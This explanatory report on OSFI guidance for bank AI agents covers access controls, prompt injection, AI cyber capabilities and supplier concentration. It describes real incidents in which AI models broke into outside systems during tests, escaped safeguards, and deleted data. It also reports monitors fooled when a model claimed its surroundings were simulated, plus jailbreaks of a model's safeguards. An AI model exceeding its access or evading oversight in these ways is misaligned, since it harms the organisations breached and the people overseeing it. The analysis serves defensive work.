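The July bulletin's fourth theme is access controls, which were at issue in Amazon's Kiro incident. Most of the practices under this theme are ordinary security measures that banks already apply to employees and software, and they are probably the bulletin's most dependable advice on agents. For example, a payment system that rejects every payment from a certain agent will do so whether the agent has misread an instruction or an outsider has taken control of it. However, these measures cannot stop an agent from misusing the access it needs for its work.

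### Identity, permission and autonomy

An agent's identity is the account it acts under, which lets the bank tell it apart from employees and other software. Its permissions determine which systems and records it can reach and what it can do there. Its autonomy is what it may do without asking a person. OSFI covers all three under one theme, but limiting one does little to limit the others.

Suppose a bank uses an agent to reconcile payments. Each evening the agent compares the ledger, which lists the payments the bank meant to make, with the payment system, which lists those that went out, and gives staff a list of the differences. If the agent has its own account but that account can open every system, the agent could delete records in any of them, though investigators could trace the deletion to it. If the bank restricts the agent to two systems but has it share an account with five other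 programs, the damage will be smaller, but nobody will know which program caused it, and closing the account will stop all six. If the bank only requires a person to approve every payment, the agent can't pay anyone by itself, but it can still read every customer's file and copy the contents into its report.

The capability of the agent's model is a separate matter again, as the OCC's example of a simple agent that can start transactions illustrates.

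### How each practice limits an agent

| Practice | What the bank would do for the payments agent | Failure it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Unique non-human identity | Give it an account that no person or other program uses | Staff cannot tell who or what acted |
| Least privilege | Leave out every system that reconciliation does not need | The agent can reach far more than its task requires |
| Scoped permissions | Let it read yesterday's payments but not change or send any | Access to a system brings every record and function in it |
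| Just-in-time access with short-lived credentials | Issue a digital key at 6:00 p.m. that expires at 6:15 | A stolen or forgotten key keeps working |
| Allow-list | Name the few tools it may use and block all others | The agent uses a tool that nobody had considered |
| API gateway | Send its requests to other systems through one point that can reject them | The agent uses a permitted tool for the wrong function, or far too often |
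| Approval checkpoint | Require a person's consent before any correction to the ledger | A harmful action takes effect before anyone sees it |
| Activity log | Record every request and review the record | Nobody notices misuse or can reconstruct it |
| Periodic recertification | Have the owner confirm every few months that it still needs each permission | Old permissions pile up |

OSFI warns about "shared or inherited credentials", and the inherited kind is easy to overlook. If a payments manager starts an agent under her own login, the agent can do whatever she can, including approve payments, and the log records its actions under her name. Using an existing login is the quickest way to set up an agent, so it is probably common.

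Least privilege is harder to apply to an agent than to ordinary software. A conventional reconciliation program takes the same steps every night, so the bank can list in advance what it needs. An agent might investigate an odd difference by opening a contract or an old email. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a draft paper from the US standards institute NIST, raises but does not answer the question of how to establish least privilege when an agent's actions "might not be fully predictable when deployed". If a bank grants access for every conceivable case, the agent will be able to open nearly everything. The bank would do better to start with narrow access and have the agent pass unresolved cases to a person. If the same kind of case comes up every week, the bank can consider adding a permission.

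An API gateway screens the requests an agent sends to other programs and rejects forbidden ones. It works only if the agent has no other route to those programs. If the agent can also reach the payment system directly, it can send the requests that the gateway would reject. Logs are also unreliable if the agent can edit them, so the bank should store them where the agent has no access.

Some American banks have begun to apply many of these measures to their own agents, according to Reuters' *Some U.S. banks tighten AI-agent controls on concern about models escaping safeguards* (2026). They are restricting agents' credentials and the systems agents can open, limiting how long agents can keep working, blocking their access to passwords and records, and adding them to the programmes that manage employees' access. Reuters relied on a handful of unnamed sources, so the report does not show how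 common such measures are, though it suggests that large banks consider them practical.

### AI harnessing

OSFI also suggests "AI harnessing", once alongside human oversight to "prevent unintended actions" and once alongside monitoring of agents. The term is unusual, and its meaning here is partly inferred. Engineers use "harness" for the ordinary software that carries out an agent's commands, so OSFI probably means building controls into that software. Because it mentions harnessing separately from oversight and monitoring, it presumably means controls that work even when nobody is watching.

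A harness control, unlike an instruction in a prompt, does not depend on the model's compliance. The bank can tell the payments agent never to send a payment, and the model will usually comply. But if the bank leaves the payment command out of the harness, nothing happens when the model tries to use it. A harness can also stop an agent after a set number of actions or hold an action until a person approves it.

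The bank should still restrict the agent's account in the payment system itself. Vendors and engineers change harnesses often, and somebody may put the payment command back by mistake. If the account has no permission to send payments, the agent still can't send them.

### What a misread instruction could do

One evening the payment system updates late, so 40 payments of $15,000 each appear in the ledger but not in the payment system. An employee who wants to know what happened to them tells the agent to "clear the unmatched payments". The agent takes this to mean that it should make the two records match. It wrongly concludes that the payments never went out and tries to send them again.

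| What the agent tries | With a shared password to many systems | With its own key to read two systems for 15 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Look up the recipients' bank details | It opens the supplier file | It cannot open the supplier file |
| Send the payments again | The bank pays $600,000 twice | The payment system rejects the requests |
| Mark the payments as matched | The ledger now conceals the error | The ledger rejects the change |
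| Report to staff | It lists no differences | It wrongly lists 40 failed payments |
| Nothing further; staff investigate | The log shows an account that several programs use | The log shows this agent and its rejected requests |

The agent with narrow access is just as wrong, and an employee who trusted its report might resend the payments by hand. But a loss now requires a person to make a second mistake, and the rejected requests are a clear warning if somebody checks them.

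The 15-minute limit makes the least difference here, because an agent whose key allowed payments could send 40 of them in seconds. The money is safe because this agent can only read. The time limit is more useful against theft. A key that works for 15 minutes a day is useless to a thief about 99 percent of the time, while a shared password works until somebody changes it. Staff may put off changing it because every program that uses it would stop working.

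The agent with the shared password is also an example of tool chaining, which OSFI lists as a risk. Tool chaining generally means using several tools in sequence, with the result of one feeding the next. The bank may allow each step on its own. Looking up a supplier is routine, and the bank might let the agent make payments below $20,000 without approval. All 40 payments are below that threshold, so a control that checks them individually would let all $600,000 through. The bank could prevent this by having the gateway cap the agent's total daily payments.

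Chaining can leak data in the same way. An agent's work may require it to read customers' payment records and to email suppliers, but an agent that can do both can email the records to a supplier. OSFI's example of a multi-step attack is "data exfiltration via tools or APIs", or getting data out of the institution. The safest remedy is to use separate agents for the two jobs and block the one that sends email from reading the records or receiving them from the other. Banks have long divided duties among employees for similar reasons.

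Even an agent with read-only access may combine records into something more sensitive than any single record. Booth and colleagues ask how an organisation should judge the sensitivity of the combined data, and how it can tell whether the person who requested it is allowed to see it. For example, a clerk might have permission to ask the agent about individual payments, but not to see a full list of what one customer earns and spends.

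### Prompt injection

An outsider could also make the payments agent do something harmful. Anyone who pays the bank's customers can write a short message in the payment's reference field, and if that message contains an instruction, the agent may follow it when it reads the field. This is prompt injection, which NIST calls agent hijacking when it targets an agent through material such as emails and websites. It is hard to prevent because a language model receives both the bank's instructions and the outsider's message as text, and has no fully reliable way to distinguish which to follow.

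Two large public competitions tested how well agents resist attacks. In the first, from March 8 to April 6, 2025, nearly 2,000 participants launched 1.8 million attacks on agents, and more than 62,000 succeeded, according to The Decoder. The agents ran on 22 leading models, and the violations included unauthorised data access and illegal financial transactions. The organisers then built a standard test from the results. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* reports that attacks in this test succeeded against nearly every agent and policy.

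The two results are less contradictory than they look. About 3.4 percent of all attacks in the competition succeeded, but many of the attempts were presumably weak or exploratory, and the organisers used what they learned from them to design the later test. A low success rate per attempt also offers little protection if an attacker can keep trying. If each attempt had an independent 3.4 percent chance of success, an attacker would succeed at least once in 20 attempts about half the time, and at least once in 100 attempts 97 percent of the time. Real attempts are not independent, but a skilled attacker learns from failures, which should improve the chances of later attempts.

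Participants in the second competition had a harder goal: to hijack an agent without its user noticing. Dziemian (2026) reports that 464 participants made more than 272,000 attacks on 13 frontier models, and that none of the models was immune. Gray Swan, the security company that ran the event, designed it with the British and American governments' AI institutes and several AI companies. A hijacked agent may still hand in a normal-looking list of differences, so an employee who reads only that list will see nothing wrong. The bank therefore needs a log from the systems the agent used, and should not rely on the agent's own account.

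AI companies have released newer models since, and *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026), the paper on the second competition, notes that results for some of them were being prepared. These models may well resist attacks better, but a bank should still assume that some attack will succeed and ask what the hijacked agent could then do. In one attack from the first competition, an agent retrieved another patient's medical record. If the agent had been permitted to access only the records of the patient it was serving, it could not have done so.

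### Agents that exceeded their limits

Agents can also exceed their limits without being attacked. In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real organisations' systems during cyber security tests. Each model's task was to break into a fictional target and find hidden information. The prompts stated that the model had no internet access, but an error in configuring the test environment had given it access. None of the prompts specified which systems were part of the exercise.

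In one incident, Claude Opus 4.7 failed to find the information in its intended target and came across a real company with a nearly identical name. It recognised in its written reasoning that the company was real, but treated it as part of the exercise, partly because it could reach the company's website from the test network. It then downloaded users' data and deleted an account. A bank's agent could likewise take access as a sign of permission to use any system that someone forgot to close off. OSFI's April advice to adopt a "zero-trust approach", in which systems verify every access request, is a good defence against this, because being on the bank's network would no longer be enough to get in.

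Anthropic replayed parts of this incident with and without changes. Without changes, the model acted against the company about 69 percent of the time. When the researchers added a notice from the company's system that access was not permitted, the rate fell to about 23 percent, and most of the remaining actions only read data. A forceful instruction from the operator reduced the rate to zero. Clear limits in the prompt are therefore worthwhile and easy to add, but they may not work as well with every model. Claude Mythos 5, which published malicious software in a public library and then got into a security company's database, mostly carried on in replays even after the researchers made it clearer that its surroundings were real, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

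In the incident with an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, the model accidentally made its own task impossible and tried to stop, but a fault in the harness prevented it. It tried to give up seven more times, and during the session it broke into another organisation's machine. A bank should therefore make sure an agent can always end a task and pass it to a person. The payments agent, for instance, should be able to return 40 differences marked "unexplained".

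Such incidents seem to be rare. Anthropic found the first three after reviewing 141,006 test runs. It later searched about 481 million records of its models' work and found no others as severe as these four. It also considers this behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody has told the model to carry out an attack. OpenAI was also affected. Reuters reported that its experimental models escaped their testing safeguards and got into systems at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, and at other organisations. One Reuters source said the incident had discouraged banks from adopting the latest models.

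To compare models, Anthropic built simulated versions of these situations. The table shows the share of runs in which each model took at least one severely harmful action in a hacking exercise, and the share in which it tried to break out of a closed environment during software, data and operations work.

| Model | Severely harmful action | Attempt to break out |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
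| Claude Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

The tasks had no legitimate solution and an automated tester was trying to provoke bad behaviour, so these figures do not estimate how a payments agent would behave. The two newer models also took severe actions only after stating that their surroundings were simulated, which was true. The second column is more relevant to banks because it covers ordinary technical work. The improvement there is large, but a bank could also get worse results by switching models, even to a related one. Claude Sonnet 4.6 tried to break out in 70 percent of runs, compared with 56 percent for Claude Opus 4.6.

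### When an agent's purpose is unclear

One objection to OSFI's approach is that logs and permissions rely on people being able to tell an agent's purpose from its actions. When an employee opens a supplier's record, a manager can ask why. If the payments agent opens the same record, a log may show it, but the entry looks the same whether the agent was checking a discrepancy or following an outsider's instruction. Booth and colleagues also consider this unsolved and ask how an agent might "convey the intent of its actions".

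A monitor can miss harmful actions whether or not it reads the agent's written reasoning. When Anthropic ran one of its monitoring systems on the Mythos 5 incident, the system flagged only about 1 percent of the model's actions, because the model had written that everything was simulated. With the reasoning removed, the system flagged about 50 percent. In another incident, an internal research model broke into outside systems, and the monitor would probably have missed it if the model had not eventually written that it had caused harm.

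Controls that check each action before it happens have the same problem. Anthropic's coding tool has a mode in which a separate AI system can block an agent's proposed actions. This mode would have blocked 66 percent of the actions in the Mythos 5 incident and 55 percent in the Opus 4.7 one, but only 7 percent in the research model's incident, perhaps because that session looked so much like a normal exercise. Such a filter is a useful addition to a harness, but a bank should not use it in place of fixed limits.

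Access limits answer this objection because they hold whatever the agent's purpose. The payment system can reject a payment without any information about why the agent wants to send it. Anthropic believes that none of its four incidents would have happened if the test environments had been isolated from the internet as intended. In *When AI doesn't know the target is real*, an article for the security company Sophos, McKerchar similarly argues that containment and long-standing security fundamentals still decide the outcome.

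This reply is largely right, but it assumes that the limits are in place. Anthropic's staff and its testing partner meant to keep the models offline, but a configuration error left them connected to the internet, and in at least one case nobody noticed for months. A bank should therefore test an agent's limits by trying forbidden actions from the agent's own account, and repeat the test after every change. A very capable agent might also find a flaw in the systems that enforce the limits, as OpenAI's models did when they escaped their own limits.

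When an agent legitimately needs a powerful permission, what it uses that permission for matters again. If a bank decides that its agent should correct the ledger, no access limit can separate good corrections from bad ones, so the bank has to rely on caps, approval for large changes, and a way to undo mistakes. McCarthy Tétrault recommends backups for this reason, noting the many stories of agents that deleted whole file systems by mistake. The backups need to be somewhere the agent cannot delete them.

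### What NIST and OWASP offer

NIST has no finished standard for agent identity. The paper by Booth and colleagues proposes a project that would produce a practical guide, with examples built from products already on the market. The paper drew over 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), the description of a November conference session on the feedback and next steps.

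Banks can follow most of OSFI's advice before the guide is published by using existing standards that Booth and colleagues list. SPIFFE is a standard for issuing cryptographic identities to running software, so it could give each agent its own identity. OAuth lets one system grant another limited access through a digital token, without sharing a password. SCIM helps an organisation create, update and remove accounts across many systems, which is useful when it retires an agent. The Model Context Protocol, a common way to connect agents to tools, already uses OAuth.

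These standards are less helpful when an agent acts on behalf of an employee. The bank then needs a record of both the agent and the employee, and a way to stop the agent from doing anything the employee is not allowed to do. NIST's proposed project would cover this kind of delegation, along with tamper-proof logs.

OSFI links to two documents from OWASP, a non-profit organisation that publishes free guidance on software security. One lists the top ten risks for applications built on language models, and the other is a 2025 report on the security and governance of agents. One of the ten risks is "excessive agency", which OWASP attributes to too many functions or permissions, or too much autonomy. A bank could use these three causes as a short test for each of its agents. It would have to check identity separately, and OWASP does not set a technical standard for that.

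Agents from outside the institution are a harder problem. NIST's project would at first leave out external agents from untrusted sources, and OSFI's practices rely on the institution being able to assign an agent its identity and permissions. A bank cannot do that for an agent that a customer uses to move savings between accounts. If the customer gives the agent her password, the bank may not know that an agent is using her account. Reuters reported that American banks have been blocking outside agents from operating in customers' accounts. This is safe for now but will be hard to sustain if many customers want to use such agents.

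## AI in cyber attack and defence

Access limits restrict an institution's own AI agents but not outsiders who attack with AI. OSFI's central claim about these attackers is that AI gives institutions less time to respond, and recent tests strongly support it. OSFI also advises institutions to use AI in their own defence, which is good advice for some tasks, such as sorting alerts. But automatic defences can cause outages, and an AI system that defends a bank needs extensive access to the bank's systems.

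### The exposure window

An exploit is a working method of attacking through a software flaw, and a patch is the supplier's fix. The exposure window is the time between when an exploit appears and when an institution installs the patch. It can grow even if the institution installs patches as quickly as it always has.

If a bank installs patches every 30 days, and the supplier of its mortgage website's software releases one just after the bank's monthly date, the bank installs it about 30 days later.

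| Exploit appears | Exposure if the bank patches on day 30 | Exposure if it patches on day 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Day 20 | 10 days | None |
| Day 1 | 29 days | 2 days |

This is the worst case for a monthly cycle. If suppliers release patches at random times in the month, the bank waits 15 days on average to install one. When exploits take 20 days to appear, the bank installs two-thirds of its patches in time, and its average exposure is under two days per patch. When exploits take one day, it installs only about 3 percent in time, and its average exposure is 14 days.

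OSFI warned in April that "fixed patch cycles" make "near-simultaneous exploitation" of institutions more likely. Banks that run the same product and patch it monthly will often be exposed on the same days, and an attacker with AI could try to attack many of them at once.

Many organisations take longer than a month to repair serious security flaws. SafeBreach (2026), a company that sells attack-simulation software, cites 2024 figures from the security firm Edgescan, in which the average was 55 days for flaws in devices and networks and 74 days for flaws in applications. These figures are not specific to banks. SafeBreach also cites a finding that attackers exploited 29 percent of one set of flaws on or before the day each was made public. Faster patching cannot help until a patch exists, so a bank also needs ways to limit the damage from a break-in.

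### What the tests found

A patch can reveal the flaw it repairs, but turning that information into an exploit used to require scarce experts. In Anthropic's *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits*, Claude Mythos Preview built working exploits from 8 of 18 recent Firefox patches and 8 of 21 Windows patches. The research group Epoch AI ran a similar experiment with GLM-5.3, a Chinese model that anyone can download. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that the model built exploits for six Firefox versions from published fixes that had not yet reached users, at about $1,000 each and without human help. It failed against Chrome. It is therefore no longer safe to assume the 20-day delay in the example, at least for widely used software with public fixes.

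The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests whether models can carry out whole attacks. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, from April 2026, the model solved 73 percent of expert-level tasks, which no model could do a year earlier. AISI also had it attempt a 32-step attack on a simulated company network that would take a person about 20 hours. It was the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts, and it completed 22 steps on average.

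The simulated network had no active defenders, and the model was not penalised for setting off alarms. AISI therefore said it could not tell whether Mythos Preview could attack well-defended systems. The model also failed to complete a second network, called Cooling Tower.

Later models overcame some of these limits. In May, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview had finished the first network in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. In December, according to *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026), two OpenAI models broke into Zero Energy, a simulated company network that AISI had hardened without planting a route for an attacker. *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round* (Kovacs, 2026) identifies the models as GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra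 and describes the network as AISI's most difficult to date. The network was a simulation, not a real bank, but the objection that AI can beat only weakly defended networks is now much weaker. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre responded by urging organisations to revisit their risk assessments.

AI models' cyber capabilities have also grown faster than testers expected. In November 2025, AISI estimated that these capabilities were doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 it had shortened the estimate to 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded even that trend, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*.

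### How soon attackers get similar models

Anthropic restricted access to Mythos Preview, but companies that publish a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, lose control over who uses it. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry, October 2026) compares these open-weight models with closed ones, whose weights developers keep on their own computers. GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model, scored 160 on Epoch AI's cyber security index. *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) places that between GPT-5.4 from March (157) and GPT-5.5 from April (162), and slightly below Mythos Preview (165), but cautions that some scores come from only a few tests.

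AISI reached a broadly similar result by another method. In July, its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put open-weight models 4 to 7 months behind the frontier, down from 6 to 10 months for models released in most of 2025. Its *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported in December that the gap had broadly held. Kimi's weights became public in November, five months after Mythos 5 was released.

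The gap gives banks time to prepare. A bank that received OSFI's email on April 29 had roughly half a year before anyone could download a model of similar ability. If the bank plans security spending once a year, that time could easily have run out before its next budget.

Price and safeguards will not hold attackers back much. AISI estimated that one long attack simulation cost $46 with the open-weight model GLM-5.2, compared with about $85 for comparable closed models. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) used simple techniques to get past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64 to 100 percent of simulated tests. They work for Anthropic, a competitor of GLM's developer, but AISI also found that safeguards barely hindered its tests of earlier open-weight models.

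### OSFI's defensive practices

OSFI suggests that institutions use AI, "including advanced frontier models", to decide which flaws matter most and repair them faster. This help is becoming more valuable because there are more flaws to repair. Epoch AI (2026) counted about 1,550 serious vulnerabilities that notable organisations published in June, more than three times the monthly record before the announcement of Mythos Preview. For each one, an AI system could check whether a bank runs the affected software, whether outsiders can reach it and whether an exploit exists. The system needs an accurate inventory of the bank's servers and software, because it cannot flag an unlisted server.

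AI can also look for unknown flaws in the bank's own code. Schneier's (2026) *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox* reports that Mozilla fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one Firefox release after using an early version of Mythos Preview. An older Claude model had led to 22 such fixes. Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in April, about as many as in the previous 14 months, according to CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes*.

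These results required more than a good model. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) calls a system for finding bugs "necessary but not sufficient", because engineers also had to remove duplicates and manage each bug until it was fixed. AI reviewers also miss flaws and report false ones. Semgrep, which sells code scanners, reports in *GLM-5.3 delivers Opus 4.8-level cybersecurity results at a fraction of the cost* that Claude Opus 5 found 59 percent of the flaws in its test, and that 74 percent of the model's reports were correct. At those rates, a bank with 100 flaws in its code would find 59, miss 41 and investigate about 21 false reports.

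Anomaly detection flags behaviour that differs from the usual pattern, such as an employee's account downloading thousands of files at night. OSFI pairs it with "adaptive access", which might mean asking that employee for further proof of identity. Because real attacks are rare, even an accurate detector can produce mostly false alarms. If a bank has a million logins a day, ten of them malicious, a detector that wrongly flags 0.1 percent of legitimate logins produces about 1,000 false alarms. Even if it also flags all ten malicious logins, only about 1 percent of its alarms are real. In April OSFI also suggested using AI to prioritise alerts, which would help staff find those ten.

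Another practice is to feed "AI telemetry" (data on what AI systems do) into the tools that security staff already monitor. A payments agent's rejected request and an unfamiliar login to the same server five minutes earlier might each look like a harmless error on its own. Staff who see both on one screen are more likely to investigate.

OSFI also suggests testing AI misuse scenarios, including prompt injection. A tester could upload a mortgage document containing a harmless hidden instruction, then check whether the bank's AI agent obeys it, whether the agent's permissions stop it, and whether staff or alarms detect it. Such scenarios would fit into Intelligence-led Cyber Resilience Testing, OSFI's existing framework for testing institutions against sophisticated attacks.

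### Incident playbooks and reports to OSFI

A playbook tells staff what to do in a particular kind of incident. One for a hijacked mortgage agent should name who can stop the agent at any hour and explain how to cancel its access keys. Staff should then save the prompts, outputs, model version and activity log before anyone changes the system, and find every file the agent touched. Restarting the agent, a common first response to a software fault, could make things worse, because the agent will read the hidden instruction again if the document containing it is still in the queue.

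The playbook should also cover incident reporting. The July bulletin does not mention OSFI's advisory *Technology and Cyber Security Incident Reporting* (2021), which predates ChatGPT but defines incidents broadly enough to include those involving AI. The definition covers any incident that affects, or could affect, an institution's operations, including the confidentiality, integrity or availability of its systems and information. BLG's *OSFI updates technology and cyber security incident reporting* (2021) notes that the advisory sets no minimum severity, unlike the 2019 version.

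| Incident | Would the bank report it? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| An outsider hijacks an agent and copies customers' records | Yes | It affects the confidentiality of customer information |
| An agent enters wrong incomes in mortgage files for a week, with no attacker involved | Very probably | It affects the integrity of data |
| An AI supplier reports a break-in that may have exposed the bank's data | Yes | It affects a third party and possibly the bank |
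| The bank blocks a hidden instruction but calls in its incident team | Probably | Activating the team is one of OSFI's criteria |
| An employee corrects a wrong rate in a draft letter | Probably not | It has no real effect on operations |

Reporting is something institutions "must" do, unlike the practices in the bulletin. They have 24 hours to notify OSFI's Technology Risk Division and their lead supervisor in writing. They can mark details as not yet available, but should give their best estimates and then update OSFI regularly, perhaps daily, until they have supplied all the details.

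OSFI does not specify in the advisory whether the 24 hours for reporting an incident start when it occurs or when it is discovered. This matters for AI errors, which may go unnoticed for days. A bank can't report an error before finding it, so it makes sense to count from discovery and contact the lead supervisor if in doubt. An institution that fails to report can face closer monitoring or a higher intervention stage. After the incident, the institution should also send OSFI its review and lessons learned.

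### When fast defences cause outages

OSFI acknowledged in April that frequent patching "can increase the risk of outages and operational instability". As an illustration, if a bank installs 20 urgent patches a month and each has a 1 percent chance of breaking something, it has an 18 percent chance of at least one failure that month. If a day of testing catches four-fifths of the bad patches, the chance falls to 4 percent, but the bank is exposed for an extra day. Two more weeks of testing could reduce the chance only slightly further, and the bank would be open to attack throughout. A short test therefore usually seems worth the delay, while a long one often doesn't. The bank can also install a patch on a few servers first and keep a quick way to remove it.

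Banks face a similar choice about whether to isolate systems automatically. OSFI suggests "faster, automated actions, such as blocking access or isolating systems". Disconnecting a laptop by mistake inconveniences one employee, but disconnecting the payment system could stop customers from paying their rent. An attacker who learned what triggers the isolation could also cause it deliberately. A bank might therefore let software isolate laptops automatically, but have a person on duty around the clock to approve disconnecting critical systems. It could still automate a smaller step for those systems, such as blocking one suspicious account.

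Defensive AI is also a risk. It may need logs from across the bank to spot attacks, and the power to close accounts and disconnect servers to stop them. It also reads text that attackers write, including emails and file names, which they could use to try to hijack it. OSFI's warning about "excessive permissions" applies here as much as to a mortgage agent, though OSFI does not make the connection in the bulletin. The safest design lets the AI read the logs and recommend actions, while ordinary software carries out only those on a short list, up to an hourly limit.

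### What Canadian banks say they are doing

Canadian banks have said little publicly about their use of AI in cyber defence. OSFI reported from the May 2025 workshop that some institutions were adopting AI-based tools to detect intrusions and unusual communications. Institutions were also strengthening identity checks and updating staff training against social engineering. In the workshop's poll, 42 percent of participants named a shortage of AI talent as a main obstacle to managing AI's security risks, and 27 percent named limited budgets. OSFI did not identify the institutions or say how many used the tools.

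More recent statements from banks mostly concern business uses. Royal Bank, TD and BMO have moved from trials to chatbots and internal tools, according to Retail Banker International. Banks have good reason not to describe their defences in public, so they may be doing more than they disclose, but outsiders cannot tell whether they are following OSFI's advice.

### Must institutions use AI to defend themselves?

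OSFI wrote in April that institutions not using AI for defence "could face a widening capability gap".

One is that attackers will use AI to move faster. The tests show that they could, and *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) reports that the cyber security agencies of the Five Eyes countries, including Canada, said in June that AI was accelerating threats. Evidence from real attacks is less clear. In September, *There's now a Cyber Weapon Index* (Sanabria, 2026) reported that attackers were using AI for phishing and some attack operations. Sanabria had seen little sign of AI-made exploits for unknown flaws becoming normal, since flaws that are years old still worked well for attackers. A wave of critical disclosures followed in October, which some called "Black October". *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) considers it the point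 at which AI's cyber risks began to materialise. Each disclosure gives attackers something to work from, though it is not itself an attack. Banks should not wait for better evidence, because they are valuable targets.

It is less certain that defenders need AI to keep up. About five full-time employees could assess all 1,550 of June's serious vulnerabilities, even if each took half an hour, and an accurate inventory would remove most from the list. Ordinary software can install patches automatically. Phishing-resistant logins and divisions between networks don't need AI either, and AISI recommended basics like these after testing Mythos Preview. The case for AI is stronger where the volume is much larger, as with alerts, or where few people have the skill, as with finding flaws in old code.

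The argument also depends on defensive AI working well enough to be worth using. Mozilla's results are good evidence that it does for organisations that write their own software. Defenders in Project Glasswing found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities, according to Fasano and colleagues. A bank benefits less directly, because it buys much of its software and has to wait for the supplier's patch. It also needs access to good tools, though access is getting easier. In September, Google launched a cyber security model for trusted defenders, according to The Hacker News' *Google, Anthropic, and OpenAI Unveil Cyber AI Models, Safeguards, and Access Programs* (2026).

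Finally, the benefits have to exceed the risks of outages and hijacking. They probably do for an AI system that only reads and recommends, but one that can disconnect the payment system by itself is much harder to justify.

A large bank with millions of lines of its own code should therefore already be using AI to search that code and sort its alerts. A small insurer that runs mostly bought software has less to gain from a frontier model. It would probably do better to start with automatic updates and stronger logins, and then look for AI-assisted monitoring in the security products it already buys.

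## Dependence on AI suppliers and recovery from failure

Every AI product an institution buys, including the security tools a small insurer might choose over a frontier model, makes it more dependent on outside suppliers. The July bulletin's last theme covers this dependence and how to keep services running when an AI system fails. Its five practices should help an institution recover from one supplier's failure, provided it tests its plans beforehand. They can do much less about a failure that hits many institutions at once, because no institution controls how many others use the same supplier.

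### How a shared supplier changes the risk

Third-party risk is the danger that an outside supplier will harm an institution, for example by going offline, losing the institution's data or going bankrupt. Concentration risk comes from relying heavily on a few suppliers. OSFI's *Third-Party Risk Management Guideline*, or B-10, calls it institution-specific when one institution uses the same supplier for many activities, and systemic when many institutions use the same supplier. Systemic concentration can lead to correlated failure, in which many institutions fail together for the same reason.

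Suppose each of five banks has a 1 percent chance of losing its AI service on a given day. The table compares five separate suppliers, which fail independently, with a single supplier that all five banks share.

| Event on a given day | Five separate suppliers | One shared supplier |
|---|---|---|
| A particular bank has an outage | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 |
| At least one bank has an outage | About 1 in 20 | 1 in 100 |
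| All five have an outage together | 1 in 10 billion (0.01^5) | 1 in 100 |

A bank's own risk is the same in both columns, so a bank could not tell from its own outage records that it shares a supplier with the other four. Sharing a supplier still matters to the public. If one bank's AI fraud checks go down and its card payments stop, many customers can pay with another bank's card, but most of them can't if card payments stop at all five banks together.

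Banks can share a supplier without knowing it. If a bank has two model suppliers that each fail on 1 percent of days, independently of each other, it loses both on one day in 10,000. But if both run on the same cloud service, and that service fails on one day in 200, the bank loses both at least 50 times as often.

Institutions can also fail together even when every supplier is online. Suppose five banks use the same model to read incomes from a tax slip, and the government redesigns the slip. If the model then reads the wrong box, all five banks will record wrong incomes in the same week. Using different models might not prevent this. Participants in the FIFAI II workshop on financial stability, which OSFI co-hosted in October 2025, warned that training models on similar data makes correlated failures more likely. An outage plan would not help because nobody would know to use it, so the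 banks would have to find the error through random checks.

### How concentrated the suppliers are

The Financial Stability Board's (FSB) *Monitoring Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Related Vulnerabilities in the Financial Sector* (2025) divides the generative AI supply chain into five layers: chips, cloud computing, training data, pre-trained models, and the applications people use. Specialised chips are the most concentrated layer, and a few companies also dominate cloud computing. Some companies now sell both a model and the cloud service it runs on. The combination is often fast and well priced, but it makes it harder to switch suppliers.

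The FSB's most useful figures come from British surveys. In 2024, the top three model providers accounted for 44 percent of the providers that financial firms named, up from 18 percent in 2022. The top three cloud providers accounted for about three-quarters of cloud use. Outside suppliers had implemented a third of all AI uses, up from 17 percent, but firms rated only about 16 percent of these as highly material. Most supplier failures would therefore have been manageable at the time. The figures are two years old, and reliance has probably grown since.

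The Canadian evidence consists mostly of expert opinion. The Bank of Canada's *Financial System Survey Highlights 2026* (2026) summarizes a February and March survey of 54 risk specialists from across the financial sector. When asked how AI could threaten the financial system, they mentioned suppliers and concentration 18 times, and model risk and cyber security 23 times each, according to the Bank's chart data. Some respondents also cited a lack of robust backup plans for AI systems, but the Bank did not report how many.

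Collins (2026) is more worried. In *AI Infrastructure and Data Centre Risks for Canadian Financial Institutions*, he writes that Canadian institutions overwhelmingly host their AI with a few American companies, including Amazon, Microsoft and Google, which together hold about two-thirds of the global cloud market. A long outage at one could disrupt several major Canadian institutions, and a political dispute with the United States could affect all three at once. He also argues that cloud failures increasingly threaten work that people cannot easily do by hand.

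Collins does not measure how much of institutions' work has reached that point. Most respondents to the Bank of Canada's survey said their use of AI was limited or moderate, and they generally did not let it fully automate critical decisions. So most institutions could probably still manage without AI for a while, but many plan to expand its use over the next two years.

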